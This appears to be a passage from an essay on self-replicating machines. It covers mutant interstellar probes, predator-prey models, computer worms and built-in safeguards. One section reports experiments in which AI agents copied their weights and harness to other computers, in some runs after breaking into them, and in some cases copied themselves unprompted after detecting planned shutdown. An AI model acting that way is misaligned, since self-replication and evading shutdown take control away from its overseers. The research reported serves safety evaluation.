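A mutant line that copies itself slightly faster can take a long time to catch up with the ordinary probes. Suppose it appears when there are already a million ordinary probes, and doubles eleven times for every ten times they double. It has to gain 20 doublings to match their number, because 2²⁰ is about a million. It gains one for every ten ordinary doublings, so catching up takes 200 ordinary doublings, while filling the galaxy takes only about 36.5. A late mutant would remain a small minority unless the probes went on competing to replace old machines. It could do better at the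 edge of the settled region, where a slightly faster line reaches the unclaimed stars first.

Copying errors can gradually eliminate a purpose even if they give the altered machines no advantage. If an undetected error disables the mission in a fraction *u* of copies, the share of lines that still have the mission after *n* generations is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. Over 20,000 generations, an error rate of one in a million leaves 98% of lines with their mission, while one in 10,000 leaves about 14%. The loss could go unnoticed because the machines would still copy themselves, as with an error in von Neumann's extra machine *F*.

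Some instructions are more likely than others to be lost through repeated copying. A mutant that loses a limit on copying leaves more descendants than the probes that obey the limit. So does a mutant that loses an instruction to leave inhabited systems alone, because it has more places to build. Sagan and Newman's fear is strongest here, because selection would work against the instructions that make a replicator safe.

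Random errors are much less likely to create a purpose than to remove one. One wrong digit may disable an instruction, but plans for a working weapon are long, and nearly every random change to a program makes it useless. A peaceful explorer is therefore very unlikely to mutate into a berserker that hunts for life and can kill it. It could much more easily lose its rule about living planets and then do the kind of damage a settler does. The exception is a probe whose makers stored a hostile program for emergencies, because a single error might switch that program on.

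### Probes that eat probes

A mutant might also take its material from other probes. They contain refined metal and finished parts, so Forgan thinks that consuming one would probably take less energy than starting from rock. The Nadjs predicted in their 1982 letter that machines would eventually "cannibalize" one another, once errors had broken the mechanism they used to recognise their own kind. Chyba and Hand made the better-known version of this argument in *Astrobiology* (2005). As Wiley reports it, mutants would abandon exploration to hunt other probes and slow the expansion so much that it might never reach Earth.

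Wiley objects that the predators could not catch their prey. Animals stop to eat and sleep, but probes move outwards at full speed and stop only to replicate, which the predators must also do. Predators that arise on one side of the home planet cannot overtake the probes spreading out on the other side. They can only leave a "shadow", a region behind them that the original probes never reach.

He concedes that if mutants arose on every side, they could enclose the explorers completely, although other civilizations' probes might still fill the gap. He also concedes that perfectly lethal predators would eventually wipe out defenceless prey, because the galaxy is finite. According to Nicholson and Forgan, he also notes that explorers remaining in regions they have already explored would be open to attack.

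Wiley's objection works best if predators take about as long to replicate as their prey. That is doubtful, because the advantage of eating probes is that most of the work is already done. REPRO spends about 1,000 years building and 50 years in flight, so its front advances at 0.6% of the speed of light. If a predator could turn a finished factory into new predators in 100 years, it would spread through the settled region at 4% of the speed of light, seven times as fast as the front. Starting 100 light years behind, it would catch up in about 3,000 years, and it would eventually reach the other sides too. It could not go further without prey unless it could also mine. The 100 years is only an illustration, but Wiley does consider predators that stop for less time, and says they could overtake the explorers in only one direction. That does not hold if they can spread through the whole settled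 region faster than the front moves.

Two groups have used the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists apply to animals such as foxes and rabbits, to work out what would happen to the two populations. Forgan placed 500 stars in a ring around the centre of the galaxy and linked each to its neighbours. For the prey *R* and the predators *P* at each star, his equations are, in slightly simplified notation:

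d*R*/d*t* = *bR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *aRP* + net arrivals

d*P*/d*t* = *cRP* − *mP* + net arrivals

Prey multiply at a rate *b* until they approach *K*, the largest number the star's resources can support. Predators catch them at a rate that depends on *a*, turn them into new predators at a rate that depends on *c*, and die at a rate *m*. Predators have no other source of material, so they die out without prey.

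With Forgan's main set of values, the populations rise and fall for a while and then settle. Without the small flow between stars, the equations give about 1,000 prey (the exploring probes) and 430 predators per star. The resources could have supported 20,000 prey, so predators remove about 95% of them. The 1,000 that remain around each star are still far too many for Chyba and Hand, who need to explain why there are no probes here at all.

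When Forgan let conditions vary from star to star, the populations kept rising and falling, in one case over about nine million years, but many prey still survived. With very little movement between stars, the galaxy took 200 to 400 million years to settle and ended up with similar totals.

Forgan's model does not really test Wiley's objection, because both kinds of probe start at the first star. It also assumes that resources never run out and that predators never eat each other. Forgan argues that none of this would change his conclusion.

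Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, question a different assumption. Foxes cannot live on grass, but a mutant probe would probably still have its ancestors' mining equipment. In their equations, *x* is the number of original probes and *y* the number of mutants:

d*x*/d*t* = *αx* − *βxy* − *Bx*

d*y*/d*t* = *δxy* − *γy* + *Ay* + *Bx*

The new term *Ay* is the mutants' growth from ordinary raw materials, and *Bx* is the rate at which originals turn into mutants. Chen and colleagues assume that *A* is larger than the mutants' death rate *γ*, so the mutant population can grow without consuming other replicators.

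The original probes now decline whenever *y* is greater than (*α* − *B*)/*β*. The mutants keep multiplying, so they always pass that number eventually, and the originals die out even if *B* is zero and the mutation happened only once. The mutants spread about as fast as the originals would have, so an observer would still expect to see a galaxy full of probes, though their purpose would have changed.

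Chen and colleagues are probably right that mutants would keep the ability to mine, since the error that makes them predators need not affect that ability. But Chen and colleagues model all the probes as one well-mixed population, so the originals have no front to escape to. The mutants in their model also never run out of resources. A limit on the number of mutants would save the originals if it were below (*α* − *B*)/*β*.

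Chen and colleagues advise against adding a "kill code", a safeguard that would stop a probe from gathering material once it has mutated too far to recognise the originals. Linking recognition to material gathering could make a single error more likely to damage both, leaving a predator that can live only on the original probes. The population would then stop growing exponentially, much as in Forgan's model, whereas a predator that can mine will carry on spreading.

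That advice makes sense only if the aim is to have as many probes as possible. Makers who care about the mission should prefer the outcome that advice is meant to prevent, because some of the original probes would survive.

### Extinction, persistence and replacement

A lineage can die out, keep its purpose or acquire another one, and the models disagree mainly because they start from different assumptions:

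| Outcome | Assumptions that lead to it |
|---|---|
| The lineage dies out | Manufacturing errors build up because the makers chose speed over accuracy, or the checks reject so many copies that failures outnumber births. |
| It keeps its purpose | The probes correct errors in the description, calibrate their tools and rarely have a broken checker. Nobody alters the program on purpose. |
| It acquires another purpose | An inherited error gets past the checks, or somebody rewrites the program. The altered probes can support themselves and copy at least as fast as the originals. |

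Forgan's model falls between the last two rows, because the original probes survive alongside predators that depend on them.

The makers have considerable influence over which row applies. Protecting the description takes little extra memory, so a careful civilization could probably keep random errors from changing the mission. It would find broken checkers and worn tools harder to rule out, and it could do least about someone who later reprogrammed a probe.

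All three outcomes could also occur in the same galaxy. Explorers might keep their purpose at a front that no predator had reached, while mutants replaced them in the older systems behind it. A badly calibrated line might die out in another direction. Forgan points out that humans have been searching for less than a century, while the populations in his model change over millions of years. Finding one probe would tell astronomers little about the rest of the population, and that probe might not behave as its first makers intended.

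## What self-replicating software has shown

Nobody has built a physical replicator that can take on a range of missions, but programmers have been writing self-replicating software for more than fifty years. It is the only kind of replicator whose makers have given the same machine different purposes and observed the results. Much of the evidence comes from worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another over a network.

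### One worm with five uses

In the late 1970s, two researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center wanted to use the hundred or so office computers that sat idle at night. *The "Worm" Programs Early Experience with a Distributed Computation* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes a program that spread across them in "segments", one per computer. A segment sent messages to one computer after another until an idle one replied. That computer then restarted and loaded a copy of the segment's program. The segments sent one another regular status reports, and if one stopped reporting, the others found another idle computer and started a new segment there.

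This mechanism only kept the worm at its intended size. Shoch and Hupp built five applications on top of it. One only kept itself running, another displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, and a third telephoned people to wake them up. A fourth divided up the work of drawing an animation, and a fifth tested the network connections between as many as 120 computers. The applications correspond to the second of Bradley's two memories, since Shoch and Hupp could change them without redesigning how the worm spread.

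The worms could not take over a computer that was in use, because only an idle machine would restart on request. Shoch and Hupp also left out the software for writing to disks, so that no worm could damage anyone's files.

These precautions did not prevent an accident. One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and by morning dozens of computers had crashed. They suspected that one copy had become corrupted on its way between machines. Each computer that loaded it crashed, which left the worm a segment short, so it spread to another computer. Some of the machines were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp had included an emergency stop command, and when they broadcast it, every segment stopped, leaving 100 crashed computers around the building.

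In *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, a 1994 paper from the University of Hamburg's Virus Test Center, Vesselin Bontchev blames the worms' inability to verify their own integrity. If corruption was the cause, a check value of the kind a probe might use would probably have caught it. But a worm could also grow too large with every copy intact. If somebody disconnected the cable between the segments of a two-segment worm, each segment would treat the other as lost and start a replacement, so there would be two worms once the cable was reconnected.

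Bontchev says the runaway worms forced the researchers to end the experiments. Shoch and Hupp say they improved the controls and added a "worm watcher", a program that could shrink or stop a worm that grew too large. After that the worms ran flawlessly, one for over a month. Shoch and Hupp's account is probably more accurate, since they were there.

### A limit that slowed a worm without stopping it

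Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the young Internet in November 1988. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction, he wanted to show how weak computer security was, and he designed the worm to take up little of each computer's time. He did not program it to damage files. It still overloaded thousands of computers, because many ran large numbers of copies at once.

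Morris had foreseen this danger. Before the worm copied itself onto a computer, it checked whether a copy was already there. But he realised that an administrator could keep the worm out by programming a computer to answer "yes" falsely, so he had the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes".

That exception was enough to make the limit ineffective. Suppose every computer on a network already has a copy, and each copy makes seven attempts an hour to spread. Without the check, each copy would produce seven more in an hour. Morris's version of the check reduces that to one, so the number of copies still doubles every hour until the computers are too overloaded to continue.

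It is hard to see how Morris could have set the number correctly. If a limit depends on outside information, an opponent can falsify it, but a program that sometimes ignores that information may exceed the limit.

### Two worms and one flaw

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows to hundreds of thousands of computers, many of which restarted repeatedly. Its author had programmed it to start flooding a Microsoft update site with traffic on 16 August. Microsoft avoided most of the harm by abandoning the web address that Blaster targeted.

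A week after Blaster appeared, a worm called Welchia began spreading through the same flaw, but it deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's repair. Its author, who had not asked anyone's permission, also programmed it to delete itself in 2004. But Welchia searched for new computers so intensively that its traffic clogged networks, including the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet, and it disrupted check-in at Air Canada.

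The two worms were separate programs, so they are a weaker example of interchangeable purposes than the PARC worms. Even so, both used the same route between computers, one to attack them and the other to repair them. Welchia's copying still did harm despite its helpful purpose, because its search for new computers produced as much traffic as it would have if the worm had done nothing else.

The idea of using one replicator to remove another was already about thirty years old. Shoch and Hupp describe Creeper, a program that moved between computers on the Arpanet, the Internet's predecessor, in the early 1970s. A later version sometimes copied itself, and a second program, Reaper, moved through the network to find the copies and log them out.

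| Program | Aim | How it spread | Built-in limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARC worms, late 1970s | Useful computing | Idle computers accepted a copy | Set number of segments, emergency stop command | A runaway, then weeks of stable running |
| Morris worm, 1988 | Demonstrate weak security | Broke into computers | Check for existing copies, ignored one time in seven | Thousands of overloaded computers |
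| Blaster, 2003 | Attack a Microsoft site | Broke into computers | One copy per computer, but any number of computers | Repeated restarts, though the planned attack mostly failed |
| Welchia, 2003 | Remove Blaster and repair the flaw | Broke into computers, mainly through the same flaw as Blaster | Deleted itself in 2004 | Removed Blaster from some computers but disrupted networks |

### The argument over "good" viruses

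Bontchev had described most of Welchia's faults nine years before it appeared. He asked members of an online forum why they disliked the idea of a beneficial virus and sorted their answers into twelve objections. When he judged existing attempts against these objections, viruses that hunted other viruses failed on ten.

Several objections are to the copying itself. The author of a virus cannot control where it goes, test it on every computer it will reach, or easily recall a version with a bug. Programming the virus to ask permission first does not always help. Bontchev imagines a virus that interrupts a hospital computer with its request just when a patient's life depends on the machine.

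Another objection, close to the problem of dual use, is that an attacker could add harmful code to a good virus and use its copying mechanism to spread that code to a huge number of computers. The better the virus is at spreading, the more useful it is to the attacker.

The most damaging objection is that an ordinary program could do the same job without the risks of replication. Microsoft had published its patch for the Windows flaw in July 2003, and nobody needed a worm to install it. Many owners had not installed it, which was why Blaster spread so far. That is a reason to get patches onto computers faster, but it does not give a stranger, such as Welchia's author, the right to install them.

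The idea's best-known defender was Fred Cohen, who had defined computer viruses mathematically in the 1980s. His 1991 paper *A Case for Benevolent Viruses* proposed "maintenance viruses" that would delete old files and check for errors. They would copy themselves only to computers where an administrator had left an invitation, and would end any copies that did too little work. Bontchev accepted that this met many of the objections. But each computer could already run an ordinary program to delete its old files, and an attacker could easily alter Cohen's viruses because they did not prove their identity to the computers they entered.

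Bontchev called self-replicating software ethically neutral and set conditions for an acceptable version. It should stay off a computer until the owner sends a signed invitation, prove its identity with a digital signature, leave other programs alone and obey signed commands to update or stop. His best example was anti-virus software that copied its updates across a company's network. Few people would call that a virus, and he thought people disagreed about whether self-replicating programs had to be harmful largely because they defined "virus" differently.

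Most of these conditions restrict how a program copies itself and who authorises it, whatever its mission. As Bontchev acknowledged, a signature only lets the victim prove where a malicious program came from. It can't guarantee that the program's mission is harmless.

### AI systems told to copy themselves

Researchers have recently tested whether AI systems can copy themselves. These systems use large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training. To act on a computer, the model needs a harness, an ordinary program that carries out its commands and returns the results. To copy itself, the system must install both the weights and the harness on another computer and start them.

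Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that two models copied themselves in over half of their trials. Pan, Dai and colleagues then tested 32 systems, ten times each, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They told each system to copy itself to a test device but did not explain how. Eleven succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion weights to 70% at 123 billion.

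Pan and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the new model and harness were running and answering queries. This standard is weaker than the Fertility Test in NASA's plan, because the copy did not have to make another copy. The system had access to the target device, so the experiment tested installation much more than spreading through a defended network.

Most of these trials show only that a system could follow an instruction to replicate. Pan and colleagues also report some cases in which a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people meant to shut it down, and copied itself without explicit instruction. This resembles the self-protection that Omohundro predicted. But the researchers built the scenario to see whether this could happen, so the cases are weak evidence of how often systems would do it in ordinary use.

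In its May 2026 experiment, Palisade Research, a Californian AI safety group, added a step by requiring a system to break into another computer before starting a working copy there. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the best success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year. In one run, a system based on the Chinese model Qwen moved between computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, leaving a copy in each country, and these copies did pass the Fertility Test.

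The 81% figure is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which has no access to its own weights and therefore installed those of Qwen, a less capable model, instead. When Qwen models copied their own weights, Palisade Research measured success rates between 6% and 33%, depending on the version and the target.

The test was also easier than a real attack would be. According to Euronews (2026), the researchers had planted the security flaws and told the systems which computers to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and doubted that the copies would escape notice on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Sending 100 gigabytes to each new computer would be very conspicuous.

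Palisade's public simulator shows how much replication depends on these conditions. The Decoder reports that, with an unlimited supply of equally vulnerable computers, the simulated Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, which means the number doubled about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit.

A team led from the University of Toronto measured the spread across a whole network, although a small and isolated one. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that used an openly available model to make a separate plan for each computer it found. Repairing a single flaw, which would have stopped Blaster, would not stop this worm because it could try another. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that across the fifteen seven-day experiments, the worm copied itself to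 an average of 20.4 of 33 computers, and some lines of copies reached a seventh generation.

The worm took about five days to reach half the network, doubling roughly every 30 hours. It was slow because the model had to answer hundreds of queries for each target. Guan and colleagues gave the worm no way to hide, and it used only known types of weakness. They also used a worst-case network, with no barriers between computers, and say that even basic barriers would greatly reduce the spread.

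The worm needed some computers with powerful graphics processors to run its model. These processors were its "vitamins", parts it could use but not make. In October 2026, Anthropic published experiments on whether an AI system could work on much cheaper hardware. According to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate*, researchers ran a model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. In a separate test on a virtual network, one model spread another to all eight available computers in four of five runs.

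The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion weights could perform many of the steps in self-replication but struggled to complete the sequence. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it, but in simplified tests without some of the usual security steps. Anthropic thought small models might replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* adds that, according to the company, no fully autonomous replicator of this kind existed yet.

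Outside experts disagreed about how seriously to take this. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the work interesting but sees "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says the likelihood of AI models spreading on their own is unknown, though not zero. Her position fits the evidence best, because researchers have demonstrated every stage of replication somewhere, but nobody has shown a complete system spreading through ordinary, defended networks.

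### Written and trained goals

Shoch and Hupp could read and replace the part of a PARC worm that gave it a purpose. An AI system's purpose is harder to find because it comes partly from the harness (ordinary code), partly from the prompt (the written instructions the model receives), and partly from training.

The prompt works much like a mission program. Each of Palisade's replicas received a copy of it, so the task passed from one replica to the next as readable text. Anyone who controlled a replica could give the same weights a different task by writing another prompt. This is even easier than reprogramming one of Bradley's shops, since it takes only ordinary language.

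The weights are different. Developers train a model until it usually behaves as they want, for example by answering politely or refusing to help with an attack, but they do not write these tendencies into a particular section of the weights. Researchers can identify what some parts of a model respond to, but they cannot yet read all of its goals from the weights.

A model's ability to copy itself has no separate section in its weights, and neither does a bad goal, so nobody could remove either one as neatly as an engineer could delete a section of von Neumann's tape. Pan and colleagues found that success at self-replication was most closely related to general skills in reasoning, language and following instructions, which also let a model do office work or write software.

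Developers can still change a trained model by training it further, but they then have to test it to find out what else has changed, and they can test it in only a limited number of situations. A check value would prove that a replica had the same weights as its parent, but it wouldn't show how either would behave in a new situation.

Training can also prevent a change of purpose, since a model may refuse a harmful prompt. That protection is weak once the weights are public. Guan and colleagues point out that attackers who fully control the computer can bypass the safeguards of an openly available model.

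An AI system's purpose can change during replication even if its prompt stays the same. When Opus installed Qwen on another computer, the new system received the instructions but had different weights. The two models might interpret an ambiguous instruction differently, or one might refuse an instruction that the other would follow. In von Neumann's design, the same description always produces the same machine, but a written instruction determines an AI system's behaviour less exactly.

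The claim that programming alone sets a replicator's purpose is therefore weaker for trained systems. Their first makers choose the training and the first prompt but may not know precisely what goals result. The claim still holds for much of what happened in the tests, where most of the systems copied themselves because somebody told them to.

### What carries over to physical machines

The PARC worms support the central idea that one copying mechanism can serve many purposes. Welchia's failure should also apply to physical replicators, since even one built for a peaceful purpose uses up material.

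A fleet of self-replicating interstellar probes could fail in a similar way to the PARC worm that split in two. Suppose its makers want ten probes in each region and program them to replace any that fall silent. A probe with a broken radio would look the same as a destroyed one, so the others would build a replacement and the region would then have eleven. Signals between stars take years, so such mistakes would be harder to detect and correct than they were in an office building.

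Bontchev's most damaging objection is much weaker for physical machines. An ordinary program can delete old files as well as a virus can, and a company can send a fix to millions of computers without a worm. Sending a million tons of machinery to the Moon is far harder, so replication has an advantage there that it rarely has in software.

Worms run on equipment that people have already built, so they provide almost no evidence about closure or worn tools. This dependence also makes worms easier to fight. Owners can repair flaws, disconnect machines or switch them off, whereas a probe mining an uninhabited asteroid would have no host whose owner could resist it.

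A trained model could also control a physical replicator. Hein and Baxter imagine interstellar probes that rely on pre-trained software. The makers of such a probe could read the instructions for its furnaces and machine tools line by line, but to predict what it would do on finding an inhabited planet, they would have to rely on tests at home with a simulated one.

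## Limits that can be built into the machine

Many of the published safeguards for replicators come from nanotechnology, where people worried about machines too small to see. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described bacterium-sized replicators that could escape from a laboratory and destroy the living world within days, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* reports that Drexler thought such a disaster unlikely and later wished he had never used the term.

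In February 1999 the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, held a workshop in California to draft safety guidelines for researchers. Drexler and Merkle both took part. The drafters took as their precedent the American guidelines on recombinant DNA, which privately funded laboratories kept following voluntarily. The main rule in the 2000 version was that artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The drafters listed several built-in safeguards to ensure this, and engineers have since proposed others for space probes.

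### Sending the instructions from outside

Von Neumann's machine carries its own description, but replicators in a broadcast architecture hold no full instructions and act only on outside signals. Freitas and Merkle describe a central computer that stores the plans and transmits them, step by step, to many simple constructors. They compare this to a living cell, where messenger molecules carry instructions for making proteins from the nucleus to the ribosomes. In an experiment they cite, researchers blocked one type of messenger and cut production of its protein by 98%. A constructor also stops when it loses its signal, so one that escapes can't multiply.

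This safeguard lets operators control the constructors' purpose as well as their numbers. Freitas and Merkle count it as an advantage that operators can rapidly redirect the constructors to build something new. A hijacker who seized the transmitter could also redirect every constructor at once. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, suggests encrypting the instructions, which would stop a rival transmitter from working without the key but would not restrain the people who own the key.

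Broadcast control works much less well over long distances. A probe at a star 10 light years away would wait at least 20 years for an answer to a report. A few such delays would hardly matter, since each is only 2% of REPRO's cycle of about 1,050 years. But if a drill broke and the constructors needed new instructions to replace it, they would stand idle for those 20 years, and they would probably need help more than once. At 1,000 light years, the wait for an answer would be longer than the whole cycle. Sending REPRO's description even once during the 500 years of building would also require continuous transmission at about 570 bits a second.

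The Foresight guidelines also suggest devices that need a signal only to replicate. A probe could carry its own plans, do its daily work alone and request permission before making a copy. Its makers would have to decide what it should do if no answer came. The rules for BattleBots, a televised contest between armed robots, require each machine to cut power to its motors and weapons within one second of losing its signal. A probe with a similar rule would stop copying itself if its makers died out, but anybody who jammed the signal could also stop the copying. Because the plans are on board, a hijacker could delete the instruction to request permission.

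### Holding back a part

The makers can withhold a vitamin that the replicator needs for copying, instead of withholding instructions. In an example from Freitas and Merkle, genetic engineers removed a gut bacterium's gene for making thymidine, a component of DNA. The bacterium can live in the gut, where thymidine is available, but dies within 72 hours outside it.

Using a related method, researchers gave tobacco plants one gene that stops seeds from germinating and another that suppresses the first. Plants with both genes can breed with one another, but when they cross with ordinary tobacco, the genes separate and the seeds can't grow. Freitas and Merkle acknowledge that an earlier approach, the "terminator" technology for crops, had only limited success.

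A vitamin, an ingredient that operators must supply, can limit copying without limiting anything else. Each copy of the molecular assembler that Freitas and Merkle designed needs 30 atoms each of silicon and tin (or similar elements) for the tips of its tools. The operators supply these atoms in a special molecule. Without it, an assembler could not reproduce but could still make products consisting entirely of carbon and hydrogen, whatever their purpose.

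Today's experimental robots depend almost completely on outside supplies. *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse*, in Science News Explores, describes robots by Amira Abdel-Rahman made of small pieces joined by magnets. If such a robot built another from ready-made pieces, people could stop it by taking the pieces away.

Vitamins fail as a limit if the replicator finds a substitute or somebody else supplies them. Silicon would be a poor choice of vitamin for a factory on the Moon, where nearly all the rock contains it. A microchip would be better, but only until the factory added a chip plant, as Bradley hoped his shops eventually would. Interstellar probes are too far away for regular deliveries, and Ellery (2022) points out in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* that cutting off centralised supplies is not a workable way to control them. The makers could still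 send a fixed stock with the first probe, as Borgue and Hein proposed for their asteroid probes.

### Making a changed description useless

For replicators that carry their own descriptions, the Foresight guidelines recommended encryption that would "randomize" the blueprint if a copying error occurred. With suitable encryption, a single wrong digit changes about half the digits of the decoded description. The machine can't build anything from the result, so the error can't remove just the limit on copying. Some common encryption methods turn a one-digit error into another one-digit error, or scramble only a short block, so the designers would need a method that mixes the whole description together.

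A check value can catch the same errors, but only if the checker works. Encryption needs no separate checker, which might approve a faulty description, because a faulty description decodes to nonsense. But a single uncorrected error ruins the copy, so the machine would have to correct errors in the encrypted text before decoding it.

Encryption protects only the replicator's blueprint. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning from Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, that a faulty robot arm might build other arms with the same fault even if the blueprint is unchanged. The manufacturing errors Kowald describes accumulate until the line of replicators fails, but a fault like this could persist for many generations.

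Freeman Dyson thought the most interesting idea in the guidelines was encryption as a defence against hijacking, and he wondered whether living cells had evolved something similar against viruses. But a replicator has to decode its own description, so it must carry the key. Anyone who captured one and extracted the key could decode the description, write a new mission program and encrypt it again.

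Bradley's virus facton would not need the key, since it brings its own program and uses only the shop's tools. It might help to follow another Foresight suggestion and run control signals through the whole device so that its subassemblies could not work independently. A lathe that ran only under the control of the complete shop would be useless to the facton.

### Counting generations

Ellery took his idea for a limit on copying from human cells, most of which can divide only about 50 times, a cap known as the Hayflick limit. The ends of a cell's chromosomes consist of repetitive DNA called telomeres, which lose 50 to 200 letters at each division. Once the telomeres are too short, the cell stops dividing.

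Ellery proposes storing a replicator's instructions in magnetic core memory, an old technology that resists radiation well. Each bit is the direction of magnetism in a tiny ring. The memory has a tail of blank rings, and the machine copies itself as follows:

1. The parent physically removes one ring from its own tail.
2. It builds an empty memory for the offspring, with a tail as short as its own now is.
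3. It copies the instructions into the new memory.

A machine with no rings left in its tail cannot copy itself. Ellery prefers removing a ring to changing a number in software because he considers removal more robust.

Suppose the tail allows ten generations, and each machine makes two copies and then stops. Including the first machine, the lineage can never exceed:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰ = 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 machines

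The restriction to two copies per machine matters a great deal. In Ellery's own formula, older machines keep copying alongside their offspring, so the population triples in each round and reaches 3¹⁰ = 59,049 after ten. Thirteen rounds give about 1.6 million machines and 24 give about 282 billion, enough for every star in the galaxy. (Ellery's figure for 24 rounds is 424 billion, apparently because he added up the populations of all the rounds, which counts older machines repeatedly.)

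Making two copies per round requires a second counter, and Ellery warns that if that counter malfunctions, the machines could multiply without control, like a cancer. In 85 to 90% of human tumours, the cells produce an enzyme that rebuilds their telomeres, so they can keep dividing.

The larger the population the makers want, the more reliable the counters have to be. Suppose one copy in a million has a broken counter that its offspring inherit. The chance of at least one such failure is about 0.2% in a lineage of 2,047 machines and about 80% in a lineage of 1.6 million. In a lineage of 282 billion, the makers should expect about 282,000 failures. A fixed stock of vitamins is safer in this respect because copying errors can't add to it. If every copy needs one vitamin, a stock of 2,046 also caps the lineage at 2,047 machines.

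As a last resort, Ellery would store a computer virus in each machine. If the machine started on a third copy in one round, the virus would rewrite its neural networks so that they could only output their own settings. He also considered setting every connection to zero, but feared that metal whiskers might grow across the gaps and reconnect the circuits. The virus would work only if something detected that a third copy had begun, and a fault that stopped the second counter from advancing might also stop the virus from starting.

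The Foresight guidelines include a simpler limit, a termination date after which the device stops working. Unlike a counter, it can end the mission as well as the copying. The device needs a reliable clock, and the date has to leave enough time for the work, which for REPRO means more than a thousand years. The limit also has no effect before that date. The Welchia worm had a termination date but disrupted networks before reaching it.

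### Counting neighbours and keeping records

A population-density limit makes a machine stop copying itself when enough others are nearby. Its advantage over a generation counter is that the population can replace its losses. But it depends on an accurate count of neighbours. Morris weakened his worm's limit because he expected administrators to give it false answers. A hijacker could also silence healthy probes to make others build replacements.

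Even a density limit that works perfectly may allow enormous growth. Freitas and Merkle quote Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", in which automatic factories keep consuming the Earth's minerals after a war. Each factory must stay within its own area, but the network as a whole has no limit. A rule allowing ten probes per star would likewise permit a trillion probes in the Milky Way.

The Foresight guidelines also call for replicators to generate audit trails. A machine could record its serial number, its parent's number and any changes to its program. If operators found a fault in a third-generation machine in the 2,047-machine lineage, complete records would let them identify that machine and its descendants, at most 255 machines in all, instead of inspecting the whole population. The records would not prevent the fault, and a hijacker could falsify them. Records from interstellar probes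 would arrive years late, and operators could not easily recall the probes.

### Probes that police other probes

The makers could send out other machines to find and disable replicators that go wrong, instead of relying on each replicator's built-in limits. Jacobstein suggests deploying such an "immune system" before anyone needs it and compares it to anti-virus software.

A policing probe that built copies of itself only from the probes it destroyed would be a predator. Forgan's model suggests that it would never eliminate its prey, and Ellery likewise argues that the two populations would rise and fall together without either dying out. He gives the length of each cycle as

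*T* = 2π√(*τ*₁*τ*₂)

where *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ are the characteristic times over which the prey and predator populations change. With 1,000 years for the rogues and 100 for the police, a cycle would last about 2,000 years. When rogues became rare, the police would run short of material, and the surviving rogues could multiply again. That is useful for keeping numbers down, but it would not remove a dangerous design.

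Police that could also mine asteroids would not depend on a supply of rogues, but they would be fully capable replicators programmed to destroy other replicators. An error in how they recognised rogues could make them attack healthy probes. They would then resemble the mutant predators that Nicholson and Forgan discuss, except that the police would have the right equipment from the start. Jacobstein compares this to an autoimmune disease and warns that skilled attackers could cause it deliberately. He proposes building in several layers of security and continually improving them, though he accepts that this could become an endless contest between attackers and defenders.

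### What each safeguard stops

| Safeguard | Does it limit numbers or purpose? | Does it stop accidents? | Does it stop a later hijacker? | Does it stop a hostile first builder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast architecture | Both | Yes, if the machines hold no plans | Only one without the transmitter or its key | No |
| Vitamins | Numbers | Yes, where the vitamin is unavailable | Only one who cannot supply the vitamin | Only one who cannot supply the vitamin |
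| Encryption | Neither, but it helps preserve the original purpose | It stops copying errors but not manufacturing faults | Only one who cannot get the key | No |
| Generation counter | Numbers | Usually, unless the counter breaks | No | No |
| Termination date | Numbers, and how long the mission lasts | Only after the date | No | No |
| Density limit | Numbers in each place | Partly | No | No |
| Audit trail | Neither | No, but it helps operators trace them | No, but it may expose one | No |
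| Policing probes | Both | Partly | Partly, unless the hijacker controls the police | Possibly, if somebody else runs the police |

Six of these eight safeguards limit the number of machines, but only broadcast architecture and policing give anyone continuing control over the machines' purpose. For example, a generation counter that works perfectly could still allow 2,047 berserkers.

A hostile builder can leave out most of these safeguards. Policing is an exception because somebody else can do it. Vitamins are a partial exception because some builders cannot do without them. Anybody who built Borgue and Hein's probe would have to supply its computers and solar cells. This would limit hostile and peaceful builders equally, but only until engineers achieve complete closure, which many replicator designers are trying to do.

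### Whether a replicator can be "inherently safe"

Freitas and Merkle argue that replicators can be "inherently safe", and that the law should prohibit any that are not. By this they mean that a replicator cannot survive mutation or evolve, and does not use living things as raw material or compete with them for resources. They would achieve this mainly through broadcast control and vitamins. Designers could then add dozens of other safeguards to make the chance of a malfunction as low as they liked.

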